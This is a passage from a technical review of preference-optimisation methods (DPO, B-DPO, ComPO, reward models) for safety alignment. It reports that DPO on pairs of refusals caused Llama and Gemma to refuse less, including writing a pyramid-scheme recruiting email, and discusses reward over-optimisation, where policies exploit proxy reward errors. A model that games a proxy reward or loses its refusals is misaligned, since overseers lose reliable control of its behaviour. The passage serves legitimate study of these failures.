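In the more worrying experiment, which used full answers, Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more harmful requests. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every harmful prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal behaviour, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it counted as the preferred answer. If both were of the same type, a small reward model chose the preferred one.

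DPO had the opposite of its intended effect. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The average log-probability of the chosen answers dropped by 48 for Llama and 59 for Gemma. When asked to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama gave two short refusals before training but wrote the email afterwards.

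The likely cause is that both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training on such a pair is like training a model to prefer "No" to "Never", because lowering the probability of one refusal also lowers the probability of what it shares with the other. Random choices gave similar results to the reward model's choices, so the reward model was not the cause. Training only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal did the same damage.

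This result also shows that on-policy data has limits. The model wrote the answers itself, so a mismatch between the data and the starting policy cannot explain the fall. But it wrote them before training, and nothing in the loss corrected it when it began to comply. Developers who repeatedly apply DPO to an increasingly safe model could have the same problem, because more of their pairs will contain two refusals.

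Ordinary safety training with DPO often works much better than this. DPO greatly improved safety in Cherednichenko and Klypa's experiments, and Razin and colleagues do not claim that catastrophic displacement happens everywhere. The difference probably depends on how strongly the two answers in each pair contrast. When Xu and colleagues removed pairs of two safe answers from the training data, the DPO-trained model became much safer. They did not set out to test displacement, but the change was in the direction its theory predicts.

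### When a fall in likelihood is harmless

Rafailov and colleagues reply that some fall in the likelihood of chosen answers is expected, and even necessary for improvement. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers before DPO, so those answers resemble samples from the reference model. For such samples, the average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

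A KL divergence is never negative, so the average on the left cannot be positive. It is zero before training and falls as soon as the policy changes, whether for better or worse. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers half the time, and training makes the better one 90% likely. The log-ratios are then 0.59 and −1.61, and their average is −0.51 even though the policy has improved.

One study tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on Reddit summarisation, using Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. As the average log-ratio of held-out chosen summaries fell, the win rate judged by GPT-4 first rose, and it declined only after the log-ratio had fallen past a certain point. A moderate drop in likelihood therefore accompanied better summaries.

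The two papers are compatible, because the number of acceptable answers differs between tasks. A post has many good summaries, so probability lost by one can easily move to another. Razin and colleagues note that displacement is more dangerous in mathematics, where few answers are correct and almost any shift away from them is harmful. Harmful requests have many acceptable refusals, so displacement should often be harmless there too. It becomes catastrophic when training lowers the probability of something that all refusals share, as it probably did with the pairs in which both responses were refusals.

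The argument from KL divergence also assumes that the chosen answers resemble samples from the reference model. Developers who use a public dataset without first fine-tuning on it cannot assume this. Even when the assumption holds, the formula explains the fall in probability but not which outputs gained it.

### Changing the data or the loss

Razin and colleagues favour choosing better pairs. They kept only the 5% of SORRY-Bench pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores and compared this with two alternatives. One added a supervised term to the loss, which raises the chosen answer's log-probability directly. The other used answers from a range of models that human raters had labelled. The numbers are average changes in the chosen answers' log-probability:

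| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled answers | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |

Filtering raised the refusal rate more than the supervised term did, although the chosen answers still became far less likely. Their average log-probability fell by 46 in the filtered Gemma run and by 59 in the harmful one, so this figure alone is a poor way to tell a successful run from a failed one. The pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have low CHES scores, so a developer with refusal labels could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only those pairs. However, filtering meant discarding most of the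 data, since refusals dropped again when the researchers kept more than about 15% of it.

The supervised term subtracts $\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ from the loss, so any drop in the chosen answer's log-probability adds to the loss. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a drop of 5 adds 0.5, which outweighs the improvement of 0.452 in the opening example and leaves the total loss higher than before training. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the same drop adds only 0.25 and the total loss still decreases, so the term discourages displacement but does not rule it out.

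Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024. As Razin and colleagues describe it, the loss gives extra weight to the chosen answer's log-ratio only when that answer is less likely than it was before training. With an extra weight of 2, the fall of 5 in the opening example counts as 15, so the margin shrinks from 1.3 to 0.3 and the loss is 0.554 instead of 0.241. With an extra weight of 3, the loss would be 0.798, higher than before training. Razin and colleagues prove that weighting the chosen answer more heavily than the rejected one pushes its probability up, as a supervised term does.

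In Suan, Cherednichenko and Klypa use a separate penalty that pulls the likelihoods of both answers back towards the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \sum_{y \in \{y_w, y_l\}} \log \cosh\left(\frac{1}{2} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The penalty is zero when an answer is as likely as under the reference model, and its gradient coefficient never exceeds one half in size. It can therefore pull steadily on an answer that has drifted far without overwhelming the rest of the loss. Suppose the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the policy gives the refusal a log-probability 5 higher than the instructions, and the refusal's log-probability has dropped by 5 since the start. The preference part of Suan's loss pushes the refusal up with a coefficient of only 0.002, because the refusal already ranks first, while the penalty pushes it up with a coefficient of 0.049.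 In a run with Gemma-2, the chosen answers became much less likely under DPO and SafeDPO, but Suan prevented this. Suan also reduced over-refusal, but this improvement may not come from preventing displacement, because Suan changes both the weighting of pairs and the penalty.

### Methods aimed at related problems

In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the problem as overfitting rather than displacement. They estimate how well a model understands an answer by its mutual information with the prompt, meaning how much less uncertain the model's token predictions are when it sees the prompt. They split 20,000 safety pairs at the median difference in mutual information between the two answers. DPO produced larger margins on the unbalanced half, where the differences were larger, which would normally suggest better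 training. But Mistral-7B was slightly less safe after training on that half, by 1.3 percentage points on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and by 4 on the harmful prompts of XSTest.

Their method, B-DPO, multiplies each answer's log-ratio by a weight:

$$\lambda_w = \frac{2\, I_l^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha} + I_l^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2\, I_w^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha} + I_l^{\alpha}}$$

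$I_w$ and $I_l$ are the mutual information of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\alpha$ is 1.5. The answer with higher mutual information gets less weight. If $I_w = 2$ and $I_l = 1$, the chosen answer's weight is 0.52 and the rejected answer's is 1.48. A further factor keeps the overall strength of each update close to DPO's.

For harmful requests, models tended to have higher mutual information with the safe answer. B-DPO therefore often gives the safe answer less weight than the harmful one, the reverse of DPO-Positive. We can compare the losses on two outcomes that DPO treats the same. In the first, both answers become less likely, as in the opening example. In the second, the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 5 and the rejected answer's falls by 8.

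| Loss | Before training | Chosen −5, rejected −18 | Chosen +5, rejected −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| DPO with a supervised term ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 0.693 | 0.741 | −0.259 |
| DPO-Positive (extra weight 2) | 0.693 | 0.554 | 0.241 |
| B-DPO (weights 0.52 and 1.48) | 0.693 | 0.087 | 0.212 |

The supervised term counts only changes since the start of training, and the B-DPO values leave out its scaling factor. With these weights, B-DPO's loss falls when the chosen answer becomes less likely. Razin and colleagues' theory would predict more displacement, yet B-DPO improved safety. On StrongReject, 92.0% of Qwen2-7B's answers were safe after B-DPO, compared with 84.0% after DPO and 80.5% before training. Every harmful request in the training data had one safe and one unsafe answer, so any displacement may well have moved probability to other refusals. However, Zhao and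 colleagues used only the harmful half of XSTest, so the results do not show whether the model also refused more harmless requests.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, try to use the difficult pairs instead of discarding them. They run DPO on most of the data but set aside pairs whose two answers have log-probabilities within 3 of each other under the reference model. For those pairs, their method, ComPO, makes well over a thousand small random changes to the model's output layer and tests whether each one raises the chosen answer's likelihood and lowers the rejected one's. It then combines the results into one update, towards the changes that did both and away from the rest, but skips the update if too few changes did both.

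This test excludes changes that only widen the gap. In one trial with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chosen answer's log-probability rose from −46.761 to −46.728 and the rejected answer's fell from −47.410 to −47.520. The changes were tiny, but in every reported trial they were in the intended direction or zero. Part of the protection may come from training only the output layer, which leaves the hidden state fixed and so rules out displacement in the one-token case.

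The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 32.6% with DPO on all pairs, 32.9% without the set-aside pairs and 35.8% with ComPO added. Dropping those pairs did not reliably help other models. A small gap in likelihood is a poor sign of similar meaning, since a refusal and a set of instructions can be equally likely. Chen and colleagues suggest that CHES might select pairs more accurately. They tested general quality, not safety, so it is not known whether ComPO would have prevented the fall in refusals on SORRY-Bench.

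For safety training, the best-supported approach is to start with pairs whose answers differ clearly and add a supervised term if the chosen answers are good enough to imitate. There is less direct evidence on how the newer methods affect displacement.

### What to log during training

Training loss is a poor guide for choosing a checkpoint. Rafailov and colleagues compared loss with win rates across many runs and found little or no relationship for DPO and SLiC. They found the same for implicit-reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. For IPO, accuracy and win rate were weakly correlated, but only because larger models did better on both.

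Developers should therefore record the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers separately, on both training and held-out pairs. The margin alone doesn't show whether the chosen answer became more likely or the rejected one fell faster. Splitting these figures by type of pair also helps, because an overall average can obscure changes in pairs where both answers are refusals. A fall in the chosen answers' log-probability is a reason to investigate, but the filtered runs on SORRY-Bench show that it is not enough to conclude that a model is unsafe.

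Developers can also track answers outside the training data to find out where the probability went. For a set of harmful prompts, these could include several differently worded refusals and several harmful answers. If the chosen refusal becomes less likely while the other refusals become more likely, the displacement is probably benign. If the harmful answers become more likely, something is wrong even if the loss is falling.

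The most direct check is to sample answers from each checkpoint and measure the attack success rate and over-refusal on held-out prompts. The first checks should come early, because in the one-token runs the probability of the opposite answer sometimes peaked within five steps. Before training starts, developers can identify a risky dataset with little compute by looking at the share of pairs with two answers of the same type and the distribution of CHES scores.

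### Why a soft target does not remove the risk

The offline reward-level loss takes its target from a reward model, but it still depends only on the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards. Suppose the policy's preference probability comes from DPO's implicit rewards with $\beta = 0.1$, and the reward model sets a target of 0.79. The loss is then lowest when the difference is 1.3. The policy can reach this by raising the refusal's log-probability by 5 and lowering that of the instructions by 8, or by lowering the refusal's by 5 and that of the instructions by 18. The loss is the same in both cases, however accurate the reward model is.

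Razin and colleagues' theory covers a wide class of losses on this gap, including REBEL, a 2024 method that fits the policy's log-ratio gap to a difference in reward-model scores. The soft-target loss has the same structure whenever the policy starts below the target, because its gradient also pushes one answer up and the other down.

A soft target offers some protection against the pairs that reduced safety on SORRY-Bench. If a reward model gives two refusals almost the same score, the target is close to 0.5 and training barely separates them, whereas DPO treats the preference as certain. A large $\beta_r$ weakens this protection. A soft target also stops training at a finite margin, but even a limited push in the wrong direction can move probability to harmful answers.

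In RLHF, a competent reward model can penalise harmful answers as soon as the policy starts to write them in place of refusals. The offline loss lacks this safeguard because the reward model scores only the two answers in each pair, not the answers outside the pair that gained probability.

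## Which level judges meaning and which judges wording?

RLHF protects against harmful answers only if the reward model recognises them however the policy words them. Supporters of reward-level objectives expect an explicit reward model to do this better than token likelihoods. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, ran the closest comparison. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, on the same preference pairs and with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so only the way of computing the score differed. They then measured accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which a reward model scores the chosen answer higher, which would be 50% for random guessing.

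### How one update changes other scores

An explicit reward model applies its linear layer to the hidden state $h_{x,y}$ at the end of the answer. Suppose one training step uses a pair with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$. If the step changes only the linear layer, the score of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{\bar x, \bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \rangle$$

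where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g = \sigma(r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w))$ is the weight of the pair. The score rises if the new answer's hidden state is more similar to the chosen answer's than to the rejected one's. The words of the answer matter only through the hidden state, and hidden states are known to encode meaning. Training on one refusal can therefore raise the score of another that has no words in common with it.

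The implicit reward depends on the words themselves. Its change is a sum over every position $k$ in the new answer and every position $l$ in a training answer. Each term is the inner product of the hidden states just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

$$\rho_{k,l} = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = y_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, y_{<l}) - \pi(y_l \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \sum_{v} \pi(v \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k})\, \pi(v \mid x, y_{<l})$$

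The terms for the chosen answer count positively and those for the rejected answer negatively. $\mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = y_l]$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The coefficient is always positive for identical tokens but can be negative for different ones, especially when each would be a likely choice in the other's place, as synonyms often are. A similar hidden state then lowers the reward of the new answer instead of raising it.

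Suppose a model answers a request with one word, and gives "No" a probability of 0.5, "Never" 0.2, "Yes" 0.2 and "Sure" 0.1. One training pair prefers "No" to "Yes". The coefficients are:

| Answer | With "No" (chosen) | With "Yes" (rejected) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.34 | −0.36 | 0.70 |
| Never | −0.36 | −0.06 | −0.30 |
| Yes | −0.36 | 0.94 | −1.30 |
| Sure | −0.26 | 0.04 | −0.30 |

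The implicit rewards of "Never" and "Sure" fall by the same amount, although "Never" means almost the same as "No". An explicit reward model can separate the two because it processes the answer before scoring it. Suppose the hidden states are (1, 0.2) after "No", (−1, 0.3) after "Yes", (0.9, −0.1) after "Never" and (−0.8, 0) after "Sure". The inner product with the "No" state minus the "Yes" state is 1.81 for "Never" and −1.6 for "Sure", so the score of "Never" rises and that of "Sure" falls.

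This weakness is separate from likelihood displacement, which happens in the one-token case only if the hidden state changes. The weakness may also be milder in long answers, since *Unintentional Unalignment* found that most coefficients within training pairs were positive.

### Words that training never showed

Razin and colleagues turn this difference into a theorem about unseen tokens, under these assumptions:

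- Training changes only the last layer, so the hidden states stay fixed.
- Every answer is a single token, and the test answers never appear as answers in the training data.
- Both reward models can fit the training pairs perfectly, and the learning rate is small enough.

Under these conditions the implicit reward model's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50%, however long it trains. Training never changes the output vectors of unseen tokens, so the gap between the implicit rewards of two such tokens stays at zero, as it did for "Never" and "Sure". One direction separates the hidden states of chosen and rejected training answers by the widest margin. The explicit reward model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that this direction ranks correctly. The explicit model can therefore still fail if the hidden states do not reflect the relevant meaning.

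Real answers share most of their tokens with the training data, so the theorem describes an extreme case. Under similar conditions, Im and Li proved that implicit reward models can generalise well to new prompts when the answers stay the same. This matters for safety because refusals tend to repeat a few phrases. An implicit reward model may score those phrases correctly on many new prompts and still score a refusal wrongly when it is worded differently.

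An experiment with short answers showed an even larger failure than the theorem predicts. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four chosen answers that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that disagreed, such as "My judgement: never". They trained four small language models as both kinds of reward model, this time updating all parameters. Both kinds reached 100% accuracy on the original wordings, including on new prompts. When the answers were replaced with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly.

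At 2% accuracy, the implicit reward almost always scored the wrong answer higher, so something in the wording must have caused the error. The opening word is a plausible cause. Both paraphrases that expressed agreement began with "My", as did half of the rejected training answers and none of the chosen ones, so training would have made "My" less likely as a first word. The experiment shows that such a cue can outweigh the meaning of an answer in the implicit reward, but with only two paraphrases on each side, the 2% figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary text.

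### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The larger study used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained them on 2,000 general chat pairs from UltraFeedback and, separately, on 1,000 pairs of maths solutions from a dataset called RewardMATH. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the chat answers in the test set and translated them into French and Spanish. A manual check of 40 paraphrases found one that had changed the meaning. The other tests came from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. The table gives average accuracy:

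| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Maths | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
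| Maths | RewardBench maths | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat, paraphrased | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Maths | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

Explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones on reworded chat answers. On the paraphrases, they were more accurate in every comparison between models with the same starting point. When the subject changed, implicit reward models often did as well or better, particularly on code.

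The chat results are weaker evidence about wording than they first appear. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit models' scores by 6.5 points and the implicit models' by 6.7, so the gap between them barely changed. Translation into French lowered the explicit models' scores by 10.7 points and the implicit models' by only 3. The explicit models did better on reworded answers mainly because they were already better on the original test answers. The researchers attribute that original advantage to wording too, because the test answers express similar content to the training answers in different words. This is plausible, but the chat experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from a general advantage in accuracy.

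Formatting may have affected the maths results, which look more decisive because both kinds of model started at 97% and only the implicit ones fell to chance on the other maths set. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found that every chosen solution in RewardBench's maths data puts the final answer in a box, while every rejected one puts it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. A reward model might therefore do well or badly on this set because of formatting, and the same problem affects the implicit models' large lead on it after chat training.

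An earlier paper, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), found a similar but smaller gap. DPO's implicit reward fitted the training data about as well as an explicit reward model did, but across five settings with unfamiliar data, its accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

### Learning to judge without learning to write

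Some researchers had suggested another reason for the gap. Raising an implicit reward means making an answer more likely, so an implicit reward model seems to need to learn to generate good answers as well as recognise them. If generating them is harder than recognising them, the model should judge answers less accurately.

Razin and colleagues prove that a policy whose implicit reward ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one may still rarely produce a correct answer. The implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference model, so a correct answer can have a high reward and remain very unlikely. A policy can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one without making correct answers more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as they were under the reference model. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor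 is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained policy may still produce one only about once in 45,000.

One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. Researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 networks, each with a valid route as the chosen answer and an invalid one as the rejected answer. On new networks, the implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit one 98.0%. Yet the policy behind the implicit reward produced no valid routes, even for the training networks.

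This result shows only that the difficulty of writing does not explain why implicit rewards rank answers less accurately. It does not refute Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why online training produces better policies. The policies may differ both for that reason and because implicit rewards rank answers less accurately.

Two other features of the implicit reward failed as explanations. It depends on hidden states from the middle of an answer, before the full meaning is clear, and it subtracts the reference model's log-probability. To test these, the researchers built an explicit reward model that averaged the hidden states from the whole answer, and an implicit one without a reference model. Each behaved much like the standard version of its type.

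A generative reward model is given a question and an answer and asked whether the answer is correct. Its score is the probability of "Yes". This is a token probability, but it measures a verdict on the complete answer. On paraphrased chat answers, the score was 66.7% accurate, close to the standard explicit models. The implicit reward's problem therefore comes from adding up the probabilities of the answer's own words, not from using token probabilities as such.

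### Explicit reward models are sensitive to wording too

Explicit reward models can still be unreliable judges of meaning, despite their advantage over implicit rewards. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 reward models on pairs of chat answers before and after changes that should not affect the preference. It measured how confidently each model favoured the better answer, which can reveal a weakness even if the ranking stays the same. Confidence fell significantly in 20 models when key words were replaced with synonyms, and in 22 after translation. The models were also fragile on safety data but held up much better on maths and code. One 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO showed no significant loss of confidence on chat under any of the ten changes. A single model is weak evidence, but its result shows that an implicit reward need not be more fragile than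 every explicit one.

Wu and colleagues give figures for safety. They trained a reward model in the standard way and tested it on RewardBench pairs, including ones in which the better answer declines a harmful request. Paraphrasing cost it 11.8 points on the safety pairs, compared with 5.0 on ordinary chat and 4.9 on reasoning. They then tried to make the score less sensitive to wording by adding a penalty:

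$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the human rating of answer $y$, $\tilde y$ is an automatic paraphrase, and $\alpha$ is 10. Suppose the rating is 4, and the reward model gives the original answer 3.8 and the paraphrase 3.0. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 6.4, so training mostly brings the two scores closer together.

| Training of the reward model | Safety accuracy, original | Loss from paraphrasing | Safety accuracy, all changes |
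|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6% | 11.8 points | 75.3% |
| Paraphrases as extra data | 79.8% | 2.4 points | 72.6% |
| Penalty on score differences | 78.9% | 3.9 points | 73.1% |

Both remedies made the safety scores much more stable under paraphrasing but less accurate on the original answers. Across all 28 kinds of change in the benchmark, the standard reward model remained the most accurate on safety. The penalty gave the best accuracy in the other three categories. It probably did worse on safety because the training data had no dedicated safety examples, so adding paraphrased refusals and harmful answers might help.

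Other reward models have handled paraphrasing well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow the preferences of individual users, reports that the models' preferences persisted after a language model rewrote every answer. The answers in each pair differ in whether they meet a user's specific requirements, which may be easier to detect after rewording than a subtle difference in safety.

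In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) compared an explicit reward model and a DPO model that share an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 base. Each prompt asked for a particular style, and only one of four answers fitted it. The explicit model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the DPO model 55.4%. In the category labelled safety, the figures were 63.9% and 55.0%. That category contains harmless requests that sound alarming, and Zhou and Li removed refusals from the answers, so it measures whether a score tracks the requested style rather than whether it detects harm.

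These studies leave an important gap because Wu and colleagues tested safety but did not compare explicit with implicit rewards, and the controlled comparison of these rewards did not use safety data. A useful follow-up would train both kinds of reward on *PKU-SafeRLHF* and test them on reworded refusals and reworded harmful answers.

### A more accurate score does not always train a better policy

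Even a score that ranks every answer correctly can be a poor training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that reinforcement learning also needs the score to differ clearly between the answers the policy is likely to write. The paper measures this by reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers.

Suppose a policy refuses half the time and gives spying instructions half the time. One reward model scores the refusal 1 and the instructions 0, so its reward variance is 0.25. Another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, so its variance is 0.0001. Both have perfect accuracy because both score the refusal higher. The paper proves a lower bound on training time proportional to the variance to the power of $-1/3$, which is about 14 times higher for the second reward model.

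The experiments trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and used a strong reward model's scores as the true scores, in place of human judgement. By compressing the gaps between these scores, the researchers built a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of only 0.11. It improved the policy more slowly than ordinary reward models that ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's answers correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. After one pass through the data, improvement in the true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. It correlated negatively with accuracy alone, partly because the comparison included the artificial reward model. Accuracy still matters in longer training, when the policy can exploit a reward model's errors.

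Explicit reward models also have the advantage of wider score gaps on chat. In the six-model study, the average gap between the two scores in a chat pair was 1.01 standard deviations for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. But explicit models also had wider gaps on code, where they were less accurate, and a wide gap that favours the worse response makes training worse. In a test of four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model increased that model's own score the most, but didn't produce the best policy because the model's accuracy was low.

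The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues found that different policies improved most with different reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that once a reward model was reasonably good, a higher benchmark score made little difference to the policy that PPO produced. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different base model than the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts. Developers should therefore test a reward model on several rewordings of answers from the policy it will train.

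A reward model's stability under rewording seems to carry over to the policies trained with it. Zang and colleagues trained two chat policies with each of ten reward models, one on clean data and one on data with typos in the prompts and varied styles in the answers. The more fragile the reward model, the worse the second policy did against the first, with a rank correlation of −0.88.

A good explicit score does not make the policy itself generalise by meaning. RLHF and the offline loss of Yang and colleagues both update token likelihoods, so the coefficients that depend on matching tokens apply to those updates too. The offline loss never scores new wordings, so an explicit target may improve how the policy ranks the two answers in a pair without improving how it ranks their paraphrases.

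## What happens when each objective is optimised too far?

A reward model's score and a likelihood margin are both imperfect measures of what people want, so either can keep improving while the answers get worse. This over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. With both objectives, quality rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference model, but for different reasons.

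### A large model in place of people

Because having people judge a policy's answers at every stage of training would be expensive, Gao and colleagues used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the true measure of quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

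They did this with PPO, usually without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For PPO, this curve fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the policy before optimisation, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. At the peak, the slope is zero:

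$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the gold score peaks near $d = 10.3$, with a gain of about 3.1, and returns to zero near $d = 28$. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than before training. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.25 would move the peak to $d = 20.1$ and raise the gain to 5. In the experiments, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the size of the proxy, so larger proxies did better because their $\beta$ was smaller.

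For best-of-n, the fitted curve was $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. The researchers chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. More preference data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random noise in the proxy can explain only part of this. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers for a high proxy score then raises the gold score, on average, by half as much as the proxy score. The gold score would still rise whenever the proxy score did, so the observed fall needs another cause, such as errors that grow as answers become more unusual.

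### What later work changed

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how their curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in gold reward cannot exceed

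$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and $p$ is the probability that any given answer is relevant to the prompt. If $p = 1$, the data term is 7.1 for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only 37%, from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. Once $K$ exceeds the data term, moving further from the reference model cannot raise the ceiling and increases the risk of over-optimisation.

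The experiments to test this used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and measured the best gold score each proxy could achieve. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a figure such as 13.3 can't be taken as a limit for PPO.

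### The same pattern without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it can still be over-optimised. Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of the KL coefficient $\beta$ for each. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. In the runs with the weakest KL constraint, it peaked about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then declined.

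*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports a similar pattern. On Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data, models trained with existing methods performed best after 30–40% of the training data.

IPO over-optimised less than DPO and SLiC, as expected from its fixed target for the margin. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO, while the 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately with every loss. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, policy size made little difference. The results probably differ because a DPO policy also supplies the implicit reward, so a smaller policy means a weaker reward.

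The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for PPO also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the agreement doesn't show that the same process produced both results. We also can't use the two studies to determine which level over-optimises sooner, because one measured gold scores on general instructions and the other measured win rates on summaries.

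Neither the loss nor implicit-reward accuracy reliably shows when quality peaks, so developers need to test checkpoints saved well before the end of the first pass through the data.

### Wrong scores and missing constraints

In RLHF, the main cause is that reinforcement learning favours unfamiliar answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Token-level losses have another problem, which is that they leave the probability of unseen answers undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues show this with three answers and two contradictory preferences. Suppose the answers are a short refusal, a refusal with advice and the spying instructions, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. One annotator prefers the short refusal to the longer one, and another prefers the reverse. If $m$ is the likelihood margin between the two refusals, the total DPO loss is

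$$-\log \sigma(m) - \log \sigma(-m)$$

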